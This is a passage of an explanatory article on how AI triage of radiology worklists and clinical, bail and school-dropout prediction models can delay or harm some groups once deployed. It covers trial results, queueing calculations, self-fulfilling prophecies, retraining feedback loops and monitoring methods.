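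The evidence that prioritisation had no effect is stronger for CT scans than for diagnosis. The confidence interval for CT rules out an improvement of more than about 7%. The interval for diagnosis runs from about a week sooner to a week later, because the trial was large enough to detect a ten-day improvement but not a three-day one. The paper's claim to have shown this "conclusively" for both is therefore too strong for diagnosis.

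### Why a faster report didn't bring a faster diagnosis

The 13 hours saved on the report are about 1% of the time to diagnosis. The saving could be larger only if an earlier report led to an earlier CT appointment. English guidance recommends a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day, but the national median wait for a chest CT in April 2025 was 15 days. In the trial, 88 patients had a same-day CT scan with prioritisation and 84 without it. Within 72 hours, 241 patients had a CT scan with prioritisation and 236 without it.

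Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report films immediately and to arrange follow-up tests. A patient whose film moved to the front of the reading list still had to join the queue for a CT scan.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radioX, had a very different result (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*). At one London hospital, they randomly assigned half-day sessions to immediate reporting, in which a radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left, or to standard reporting within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days with standard reporting.

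Standard reports at that hospital already took a median of only one hour, compared with zero for immediate reports. RadioX therefore brought reports forward by about an hour, yet diagnoses came a month earlier. LungIMPACT hardly changed the time to diagnosis, even though it brought reports forward by 13 hours, so faster reporting can't explain the difference between the trials. In radioX's immediate group, patients with suspicious X-rays were still in the building, and staff offered them a CT scan that day. Fifteen of the 49 patients with cancer in radioX had a same-day scan.

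The true benefit in radioX could be much smaller than a month, because there were only 27 cancers in one group and 22 in the other. Its result still suggests that LungIMPACT lacked immediate review of flagged films. The LungIMPACT researchers considered requiring a radiologist to review every flagged film before the patient left, but decided that this would test a new pathway and not a new reading order. They now advise hospitals not to use worklist prioritisation on its own for these patients. They suggest that services could instead have a person review each flagged film immediately and start follow-up tests if that person confirms the problem.

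Reading a scan early also doesn't help if the reader sees nothing wrong. For 53 of the 558 cancers, qXR marked something abnormal but the reader reported the film as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both qXR and the reader found an abnormality. Some of these tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray, and qXR may have marked something else. Either way, reading these films first would only have produced the normal report sooner.

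The trial was also limited to one product and to weekday X-rays from family doctors, and it had no group without AI. Radiographers in both groups could also pick out worrying films, so prioritisation had to improve on whatever sorting they already did.

About 0.6% of patients in each group were diagnosed with lung cancer, so the reading order had little visible effect on the recorded diagnoses that a hospital might use to retrain its software.

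### What early reading costs everyone else

Flagging a scan doesn't give the radiologist more time to read. Suppose one radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes per scan, with exponentially distributed reading times, so most are short and a few are very long. Scans arrive at random, about 5.4 an hour, and keep the radiologist busy 90% of the time. The radiologist always finishes one scan before starting another.

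A new scan has a 90% chance of arriving while the radiologist is reading. With exponential times, the expected time left on that reading is always 10 minutes, however long it has already taken. A new arrival therefore waits an average of R = 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes for the scan in hand, plus the time for any scans ahead of it in the queue. Let ρ be the total load, 0.90, and ρ₊ the part of the load that comes from flagged scans. If the software flags 20% of scans, ρ₊ = 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18. Standard formulas from queueing theory, which Mastrianni and colleagues use in their model, give the mean waits before reading begins:

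No flags: R / (1 − ρ) = 9 / 0.10 = 90 minutes

Flagged scans: R / (1 − ρ₊) = 9 / 0.82 ≈ 11 minutes

Other scans: R / [(1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)] = 9 / (0.82 × 0.10) ≈ 110 minutes

A flagged scan waits for the scan in hand and for about two minutes' worth of other flagged scans. An unflagged scan waits for everything already in the queue and for any flagged scans that arrive before its turn. With 20% of scans waiting 11 minutes and 80% waiting 110, the overall mean is still 90 minutes. (The paper also prints a simpler pair of formulas for this situation, but they give 2 and 112 minutes, the waits when the radiologist drops the scan in hand as soon as a flagged one arrives.)

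The effect of a flag depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is:

| Load | Mean wait without flags | Flagged scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 11 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 12 minutes | 235 minutes |

The overall mean turnaround time can't change unless people read faster or work longer, so it can be used to check claims about triage software. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) timed eight radiologists in Singapore reporting a total of 1,054 chest X-rays. Each radiologist reported the same films twice, at least four weeks apart, first in order of arrival and then in an order set by AI. Mean turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82.

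Most of that improvement can't have come from the new order. Normal films went to the back of the list, yet their median turnaround fell from 672 minutes to 64. In the second session the radiologists also used software that drafted their reports, which cut the median time spent on each film from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

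Faster reporting doesn't fully explain the fall. If the radiologists had shared the 1,054 films equally, at about 2 minutes each, every radiologist would have finished in less than four and a half hours, but the mean turnaround in the first session was 14.6 hours. That session was part of the department's live routine, while the second used a saved set of films, so interruptions and breaks may account for much of the difference. The study also measured turnaround from the start of the reporting session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. The effect of order is clearer within the second session, although only 28 films were critical. Median turnaround there was 19 minutes for critical films and 64 minutes for normal ones, whereas the first session showed no significant difference between the categories.

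A similar question applies to LungIMPACT, where the median time to report fell across flagged and unflagged films combined. A median can fall even when the mean doesn't. The fastest quarter of reports came within 6.6 hours on prioritised days, compared with 15.8 on other days, while the slowest quarter took at least 93 hours, compared with 99. Staff may also have worked faster on days with alerts.

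Some of the gain probably came from delaying films in the comparison group. The typical film waited more than a day, so films from prioritised days and other days must often have been in the same queue. A flagged film from Tuesday could then overtake an unflagged one from Monday, when prioritisation was off.

The one-radiologist example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose half of the scans arrive on prioritised days, the software flags 20% of those, and all scans share one queue. The mean wait would be 81 minutes for scans from prioritised days and 99 minutes for the rest. A trial would show a saving of 18 minutes, although prioritising scans every day would not change the mean wait.

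The faster reporting in LungIMPACT may therefore overstate what a hospital would gain from prioritising scans permanently. The overlap would also have favoured the prioritised days on diagnosis, which makes the lack of effect there more convincing. Switching the order by week, as the grants office could, would reduce the overlap.

### Urgent scans without a flag

A triage device harms patients mainly through the urgent scans it doesn't flag. Suppose the software in the one-radiologist example catches 90% of urgent cases. (In LungIMPACT, qXR marked at least one abnormality on the films of 503 of the 558 patients with cancer, also about 90%.) Of 100 urgent scans, 90 wait an average of 11 minutes and the other 10 wait 110. The mean wait for urgent scans falls from 90 minutes to about 21, but the 10 missed patients wait 20 minutes longer than they would have without the software.

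Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), also at the FDA, use this kind of average to judge triage devices in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. Their formula for the mean wait of patients with the target disease is:

W_D = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

Se is the device's sensitivity, the share of diseased scans it flags. W₊ and W₋ are the mean waits for flagged and unflagged scans. For one radiologist with an 80% load and 10-minute readings, they find that a typical device saves a diseased patient about 36 minutes. (They also mention a saving of about an hour, but the mean wait without the device would be only 40 minutes.) They assume that the radiologist interrupts the current reading whenever a flagged scan arrives, so the saving would be smaller for a radiologist who finishes that reading first.

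For strokes caused by a blocked artery, Thompson and colleagues estimate the health benefit of the minutes saved. They cite evidence that treating patients 15 minutes sooner leaves 3.9% of them less disabled. Applying that figure to the reading list assumes that each minute saved there also brings treatment forward by a minute. A hospital with a stroke team standing by might achieve this, but LungIMPACT shows that a later queue can cancel out the time saved.

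The formula covers only the disease that the device looks for. In general, triage shortens the wait for a group of patients if the software flags their scans more often than it flags scans overall. In the one-radiologist example, patients with a condition whose scans had the same 20% chance of a flag as any other would still wait 90 minutes on average. Those with a condition whose scans had a lower chance would wait longer than before. Triage is therefore likely to lengthen the wait for patients with an urgent condition that no device targets, since only false alarms can move their scans forward.

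Mastrianni and colleagues modelled this problem for brain scans. Their imaginary hospital has one device for blocked large arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding under the brain's outer membrane. It has no device for subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain and also needs urgent treatment. They used formulas and computer simulations, with disease rates from published studies and the average accuracy of FDA-cleared devices. In the model, patients with either targeted condition waited less, but those with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer.

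Their formulas and inputs, with an 80% load, 30 minutes per scan and a radiologist who finishes each scan before starting another, give an average wait of two hours for every group without devices. With both devices, the wait is a little under 40 minutes for the two targeted conditions and about 140 minutes for subarachnoid haemorrhage. The devices flag about 23% of all scans but only about 7% of those with subarachnoid haemorrhage, and those flags are mistakes by the subdural device.

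If a device made more mistakes of this kind, patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage would be delayed less, and with enough mistakes they would wait less than they did without any device. Patients with subdural bleeding would then lose some of their advantage. Giving one targeted condition priority over the other makes almost no difference to patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, because they mostly still wait behind patients with either condition.

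An earlier version of the model, for a single device, has been tested clinically, but the version for several devices has not. The model also leaves out doctors who suspect a haemorrhage and ask for an immediate reading, so the extra delay may fall mostly on patients whose bleeding nobody suspects. Mastrianni and colleagues argue that any assessment of a triage device should include patients outside its target group. A trial that measured waiting times only for the target disease would miss this harm.

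### A limit on how long any scan can wait

An early attempt to protect patients whose findings the software missed came from Hamburg. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays using arrival and reporting times from a university hospital. Their software looked for eight findings and ranked them by urgency, with pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) at the top. A maximum-wait rule moved any X-ray that had waited too long to the front, regardless of its ranking.

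| Reading order | Mean time to report, pneumothorax | Longest time, pneumothorax | Longest time, congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes | 916 minutes |
| AI priority, few false alarms | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes | 2,018 minutes |
| AI priority, few missed cases | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes | 1,877 minutes |
| AI priority with few false alarms and a maximum wait | 39 minutes | 979 minutes | 1,357 minutes |
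| Perfect AI priority | 30 minutes | 320 minutes | 510 minutes |

AI priority more than halved the mean wait for pneumothorax, but the longest wait was almost five hours longer than under order of arrival. At the setting with few false alarms, the software missed 18% of pneumothoraces, and those films went towards the back of the list. Better models have appeared since 2020, and the row for perfect software suggests that improvement would mainly shorten the longest waits. Compared with the 2020 software, perfect software reduces the mean by only about 5 minutes but the longest wait by more than 14 hours.

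Making the software more cautious didn't remove the danger. When Baltruschat and colleagues reduced the share of missed cases to 5% for every finding, the longest time for pneumothorax went up. False alarms rose to 20% for pneumothorax and 72% for lung masses, so a film the software missed had more films ahead of it. Similarly, in the one-radiologist example, the mean wait for an unflagged scan rises from 110 minutes to 164 if the software flags half of all scans instead of a fifth.

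The maximum-wait rule worked better, cutting the longest time for pneumothorax by more than three hours and adding only about 3 minutes to the mean. The longest time was then 979 minutes, 10% above the 890 under order of arrival, although according to the paper it was back to the existing standard. For congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, the longest time was 48% higher than under order of arrival. Each longest time is the single worst result in a very large simulation, so small differences between them mean little.

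The rule doesn't depend on anyone knowing which films the software has misjudged, but it uses the same limited reading time as everything else. If a department sets the limit too low, nearly every film reaches it, and the department again reads films roughly in order of arrival.

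## Survival predictions that guide treatment

A survival prediction can determine whether a patient gets treated, so it can affect the outcome much more than the order in which scans are read does. Doctors offer cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. But when a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, they may keep it for the patients with the best predicted outlook.

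Hospitals mostly judge these models by how accurately they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a model can harm some patients even when the model sorts patients as well as it did before the hospital adopted it, or better.

### What the theorem says

The proof covers a deliberately simple case. Each patient has one relevant feature, *x*, with two possible values, such as a slow-growing or a fast-growing tumour. Before the model arrived, the hospital treated everyone or no one. The model, *f*, predicts the chance of an outcome Y = 1, such as surviving for six months. The hospital then treats only the patients whose prediction is above a cut-off, λ:

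π_f(x) = 1 (treat) if f(x) > λ, and 0 (do not treat) otherwise

With π₀ as the old policy, and survival as the outcome, van Amsterdam and colleagues use two definitions:

- A model is harmful if its use lowers some group's chance of survival: p_f(Y = 1 | x) < p₀(Y = 1 | x).
- A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it: AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀).

The second definition is looser than the usual meaning of the term, since it includes a model whose use changes nothing.

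The main theorem assumes that the new policy treats one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. If the treatment improves survival in both groups, the AUC always rises because the policy moves survival in the direction of the predictions. The hospital either starts treating the group with higher predicted survival or stops treating the group with lower predicted survival.

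Taking treatment away causes the harm. Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome with treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the new policy harms the untreated group whenever the treatment was helping them, that is, whenever p(Y₁ = 1 | x) > p(Y₀ = 1 | x).

Neither result depends on the model's accuracy on the old records, so even a worthless score, like the one based on surnames, can be self-fulfilling.

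### A worked example with radiotherapy

In the paper's example, patients near the end of life receive radiotherapy to ease their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to give it only to those a model predicts will live longest. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model gives patients who have them a lower chance of surviving six months. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

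The following numbers are invented. Suppose the centre has 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not change the survival rate of patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it by 20 percentage points for those with fast-growing ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival, all patients | AUC |
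|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours (the model's policy) | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Only fast tumours | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |

When a model makes only two predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors given the higher prediction and the share of non-survivors given the lower one. With everyone treated, 350 of the 600 survivors had slow tumours (58.3%) and 250 of the 400 who died had fast ones (62.5%), so the AUC is 0.604. Under the model's policy, both shares are 350 out of 500, so the AUC is 0.70.

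The model's policy leads to 100 more deaths, yet the AUC rises by about 0.10. The centre could have halved its use of radiotherapy without any extra deaths by treating only the fast tumours. If it chose between these two policies by AUC, it would pick the model's policy despite the extra deaths.

Checking calibration would show that something had changed, because the model predicts 50% survival for fast tumours and only 30% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if its use changed no patient's chance of the predicted outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far, because they count only survival. If the centre used the predictions to stop treating slow tumours, the model would stay calibrated and 500 patients would avoid the side effects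 of a treatment that wasn't helping them.

Poor calibration also doesn't show whether patients are doing better or worse, and retraining removes it as a warning. After the centre retrains the model on the new outcomes, it predicts 70% and 30%. With a cut-off of 60%, the same patients go untreated, so the model is now calibrated and performatively stable, with an AUC of 0.70. The new data don't show that patients with fast tumours once had a 50% chance of survival.

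In this simple setting, a hospital that remembers its old policy can still work out whether the model helped:

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients expected to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
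| Patients expected to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals rarely fit the table, because their doctors were already treating some patients and not others.

### How likely this is in practice

The evidence for harmful self-fulfilling models is so far mathematical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated treatments that help on average and found such models across a range of treatment effects, even when the treatment didn't work much better in one group than in the other. Some of the models had AUC gains of more than 0.1. They don't report a case from a working hospital, and they leave models with many features for later research.

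The danger also depends on how many hospitals ration care this way. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* that the National Health Service doesn't yet use outcome-prediction models very widely. In a hypothetical example from Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the same university, a hospital buys a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement, planning to give extra physiotherapy to patients with a poor outlook. But physiotherapy is scarce, so the hospital reserves it for those with the best predicted recovery. The others recover slowly, which makes the tool look accurate.

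A fixed exclusion rule can also stay in place after the facts behind it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses a form of artificial lung support to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Some stem-cell transplant patients fall below that threshold. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

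Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment after a forecast of death and the patient dies, the forecast was transformative if treatment would have saved the patient and operative if it wouldn't have. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't learn from them whether the forecast was right.

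### When a successful model looks wrong

The reverse can also happen in the radiotherapy example. Suppose the centre initially treated no one, and 70% of patients with slow tumours and 30% of those with fast ones survived. It then uses the model to identify and treat the patients with the worst outlook. Survival rises from 50% to 60%, while the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

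It might instead retrain the model, which would then underestimate untreated patients' risk, just as the retrained readmission model does. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this kind of retraining "naive" updating. In their example, a score for emergency hospital admission shows that a drug raises the risk, and doctors take patients off it. A second model, trained on what the patients were taking when the first model scored them, makes the drug look safer than it is. If the second model replaces the first, doctors have less reason to stop prescribing the drug.

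In symbols, the first model, ρ₀, estimates the average outcome for patients with features X:

ρ₀ estimates E[Y | X]

The second estimates the average outcome after staff have seen the first model's scores and acted on them:

ρ₁ estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

The hospital then switches off ρ₀ and uses ρ₁ in its place, so the conditions under which ρ₁ was accurate no longer exist.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital keeps retraining its model on the latest outcomes. A group of its patients has a 40% risk of admission without extra help, and for each percentage point of predicted risk, the hospital gives enough help to lower the actual risk by half a point. The first model predicts 40%, and the actual risk falls to 20%. The second model therefore predicts 20%, so the hospital gives half as much help and the risk rises to 30%. After further rounds, the predicted and actual risk both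 settle at about 27%. The final model is accurate, but patients are worse off than they were under the first model, whose prediction was 20 points too high.

If every point of predicted risk lowered the actual risk by a full point, the predictions would oscillate between 40% and 0%, and every second model would direct no help to these patients. Liley and colleagues show that repeated naive updating can produce both patterns. They also show that a better method of fitting the model doesn't prevent the problem, and that performance can worsen even as the method improves.

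### Holding back a group

One remedy is a hold-out group, a random set of patients whose doctors don't see the score. Because the score can't affect these patients' care, their outcomes show the risk the model is supposed to predict. The hospital can train each new model on data from these patients alone. It can also compare their outcomes with everyone else's to find out whether using the score helps.

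Patients in the hold-out group miss the benefit of the model. In the admissions example, the first model cuts the risk from 40% to 20%, so a hold-out group of 500 would have about 100 avoidable admissions. A group that size would let the hospital estimate the underlying risk to within about 4 percentage points. A group of 125 would have only 25 avoidable admissions, but the margin of error would double to nearly 9 points. Because medicine and populations change, the hospital would have to keep a hold-out group for as long as it wanted to update the model.

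Testing some models by withholding their predictions from a random group of patients could lead to deaths. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) examines how to check models after deployment. An earlier version of the paper describes an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that studies had linked to fewer hospital deaths. Withholding those alerts at random would be hard to defend. The paper mentions randomly withholding recommendations as an option only where it is ethical.

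The case for a hold-out group is much stronger before anyone knows whether a score helps. In the radiotherapy example, patients treated without the model would do better, with 60% survival against 50% for the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some randomly chosen care-givers get access to the model. This design reduces the chance that a doctor who has learned from the score applies that knowledge to patients in the comparison group. They warn against simply comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model, since other things may have changed meanwhile.

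Hold-out patients still get ordinary care, which may include treatment their doctors choose using their own judgment. Their outcomes therefore show what happens without the score, not what happens without treatment.

A hospital could avoid withholding anything by giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. This leaves the model with less data, and the remaining patients are not a random sample, because patients whose care didn't change mostly had unremarkable scores.

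### Monitoring only the untreated

Feng and colleagues' method applies to models that predict what will happen to a patient under standard care. Nobody can observe that outcome once a doctor gives the patient extra treatment, so the researchers monitor only patients who received standard care.

Tracking the overall error rate or the AUC among untreated patients would cause false alarms. Suppose a model correctly gives half of all patients a 10% risk of a bad outcome and the other half a 40% risk. When doctors treat no one, 25% of the monitored patients have a bad outcome. As doctors come to trust the model and treat most of the high-risk patients, the rate among untreated patients drops towards 10%, although neither the model nor the disease has changed.

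The solution is to compare patients with the same score. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40%, the observed rate should remain 40% no matter how many other patients the doctors treat. This works if either of two assumptions holds.

The first assumption is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same score (and, if the comparison accounts for them, the same other recorded facts), the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how patients would have done without treatment. The assumption fails if a doctor chooses between two patients with the same score by treating the one who looks sicker, because the untreated patients are then healthier than their scores suggest.

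The second assumption allows for this kind of selection as long as its effect stays constant. At every score *q* and every time *t*,

E[Y_t(0) | score = q] − E[Y_t(0) | score = q, untreated] = h(q)

Y_t(0) is the outcome under standard care, and *h*(*q*) is a gap that may vary with the score but not over time. For example, if doctors always treat the sickest patients, untreated patients with a 40% score might have a 30% outcome rate. A later rise to 35% would still show that the risk had gone up by 5 points.

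Hospitals can't fully check either assumption from their records. The second is likely to fail when doctors begin to suspect that the model has gone wrong and rely more on their own judgment, which changes the gap just when monitoring matters most.

To decide when to raise an alarm, Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control. In its simplest form, it adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions:

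C(t) = the largest value, over starting points s, of | sum from s to t of (Y_i − p_i) |

Here p_i is the predicted risk for patient *i*, and Y_i is 1 if the bad outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 20% and 35 of them have the bad outcome, the sum grows by 15. The hospital simulates how large the sum could get by chance if the model were still correct, and issues an alert when the real sum exceeds that limit. The limit changes with the mix of patients.

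Simulations showed that excessive trust in a model can hide its faults. In one, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. If the model became inaccurate mainly for the highest-risk patients, the monitoring alarm came much later than when doctors ignored the score, because treatment left few of those patients in the monitored group. Trust made little difference to when the alarm came if the model became equally inaccurate for low-risk patients.

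The researchers also applied the method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the alarm went off for a version they had left unchanged, while a version they kept retraining stayed calibrated. If the first assumption holds, retraining on untreated patients and using separate data for monitoring avoids the error that Liley and colleagues describe.

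This kind of monitoring would not have protected the radiotherapy patients. The centre trained its model when everyone received radiotherapy, so the model predicts survival with treatment. The corresponding check would compare those predictions with the outcomes of patients who still get treated. These patients all have slow tumours, and 70% of them survive, as the model predicts. The check would show that the forecast is correct, but it would miss the harm that comes from using the forecast to decide who should be treated.

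### Predicting the result of each decision

A predictor would guide treatment better if it forecast the outcome under each decision, as Kim and Perdomo's does. It would forecast 70% survival for patients with slow tumours, with or without radiotherapy, and for those with fast tumours, 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without. The centre would see that only patients with fast tumours benefit from radiotherapy, and the forecasts would stay correct after the centre changed its policy.

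The centre couldn't learn all four numbers from its own records. It has always treated everyone, so it has no data on untreated patients. It would need a trial or data from hospitals that didn't treat everyone.

Imai and colleagues extend this approach by also asking how much each result matters. They apply it to bail, where a judge decides whether a newly arrested person must pay money to go free before trial. For each defendant there are two possible outcomes, one if released without bail and one if the judge sets cash bail, which makes four types:

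| Type | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if bail is set? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes |

A risk score predicts only the first outcome, so it can't separate preventable defendants from hopeless ones. A triage score estimates the chance that a defendant belongs to each type. The court also assigns a value to each decision for each type, including a penalty for setting unnecessary bail, and the best decision has the highest expected value. The paper presents this framework and uses it to evaluate an existing score, but doesn't build a triage score for courts to use.

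The existing score is the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new offence, and it comes with a recommendation. In a randomised trial with data on 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, judges received the assessment for only some defendants. The judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, so defendants couldn't tell whether the judge had the score.

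| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Rearrested within two years | 16.3% | 17.1% |

The score clearly changed judges' decisions. They had been harsher than its recommendations without it, and released about 5 more defendants in every 100 when they could see it. Rearrest rates with and without the score, calculated from the figures reported for each combination of decision and recommendation, differed by 0.8 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a difference that large, so the trial doesn't show that the extra releases led to more crime, though it can't rule out a small increase.

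Whether judges did better with the score depends on how harmful cash bail is considered to be. The court has to make that judgment, since the trial can only provide estimates of what each decision leads to. The more harm Imai and colleagues attributed to cash bail, the more often their analysis favoured giving judges the score. Adding a small penalty for unnecessary bail generally had the same effect, though larger penalties added less. The best policy could also change substantially once they distinguished bail that prevented a rearrest from bail that made no difference.

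### Fairness measures after deployment

The same problem affects tests of a model's fairness, many of which compare predictions with recorded outcomes in two groups, such as men and women. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a model can pass such a test in training but fail it in use because the decisions have changed, even if the same kinds of people apply.

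In a simulated example, a lender predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants do. A loan multiplies their odds by ten, raising that to about 81%. At first the lender approves 30% of low-income applicants in both groups. About 45% of all low-income applicants in each group then become homeowners, so predicting that a low-income applicant won't become one is correct 55% of the time in both groups.

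Suppose the lender then tries to help the group with lower average income by approving 80% of its low-income applicants. About 71% of them now become homeowners, so the negative prediction is correct for only 29%. In the other group it is still correct for 55%. By this measure the model has become unfair because more people in the poorer group bought homes. An auditor who retrained the model in response would be treating the policy's success as a fault.

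Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measuring fairness by what would have happened under a fixed decision. Without a loan, 70% of low-income applicants in each group would not have become homeowners. That figure is the same before and after the policy changes, so the model passes the test both times. The policy change also doesn't affect tests that use only predictions and not outcomes, such as whether both groups receive positive predictions equally often.

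### Outcomes that nobody can observe

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that they rely on outcomes that never happened. A judge either sets bail or doesn't, so no one can check whether the other decision would have changed a particular defendant's outcome. A model that predicts recorded outcomes can at least be tested against them.

The usual reply is that decisions about policy need only averages, and a randomised trial can supply those. Suppose a trial finds that 30 of every 100 defendants are rearrested if released and 20 of every 100 if judges set bail. At least two very different mixes of people would fit these results:

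| | Safe | Preventable | Hopeless | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mix | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Second mix | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

In both cases, setting bail for everyone prevents 10 rearrests overall. If the court weighs the harm of bail and the harm of each rearrest separately and adds them up, it doesn't need to know which mix is real. Imai and colleagues require values to be additive in this way for that reason. The restriction rules out some reasonable views. For example, a court might think it worse to cause a crime by setting bail than to fail to prevent one. It would then much prefer the first mix, but it couldn't learn from the trial which mix it had.

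The Utah trial also randomised whether judges saw the score, not the bail decision. To estimate the effect of bail, Imai and colleagues must assume that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice was unrelated to how the defendants would have behaved. This is more believable than usual because the judges had only files, and the researchers obtained the same material, including the police officers' written accounts. It would be much harder to defend in a hospital, where doctors examine patients in person and notice things they don't write down. Comparing judges with and without the score doesn't require the assumption when the only choice is between release and bail.

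The objection also applies to ordinary risk scores. A score for the risk of sepsis without extra treatment predicts something that nobody observes in the patients who get that treatment, and those are mostly the patients with the highest scores.

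## School dropout warnings: ranking pupils by chance of graduating

Schools that use dropout scores also can't tell whether a pupil who graduated after a warning would have graduated without one. In Wisconsin, a fixed cut-off decided which pupils got a warning, so researchers could compare those who only just got one with those who only just missed it. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, the first large study of whether such warnings change who graduates. Kim and Perdomo also use graduation scores as their main example of outcome performativity, because a warning might change whether a pupil graduates but can't change last year's test results.

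### From a score to a risk label

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100 for their estimated chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the main inputs were the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test results. The model also used the pupil's school, race, gender, disability and family income.

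To turn the score into a label, the department added and subtracted a margin of error and compared the result with 78.5:

- High risk: score + margin is below 78.5
- Moderate risk: the range from score − margin to score + margin includes 78.5
- Low risk: score − margin is above 78.5

The margin was about 3 points for most pupils, so those scoring below about 75.5 were labelled high-risk and those scoring above about 81.5 were labelled low-risk. Each year about 11% of pupils got the high-risk label and 6% got the moderate-risk label.

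School and district staff saw the scores on a secure website, which the department updated every August and April, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections The State Role in EWS* (2015). High-school counsellors mainly used them to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not tell schools what help to give, so the same label could lead to tutoring in one school and no help in another. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that nobody systematically recorded what help schools gave.

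Perdomo and colleagues had records for about 215,000 pupils whom the system scored in eighth grade. About 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. The AUC was 0.80, so the scores sorted pupils fairly well.

The scores did worse as probabilities. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of around 35 and non-White pupils around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out. If the warnings led to help that worked, the scores would also look too pessimistic, because some pupils would graduate as a result. But to account for the White pupils' low scores, that help would have had to more than double their chances of graduating, far more than any effect the study found.

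### Measuring the effect at the cut-off

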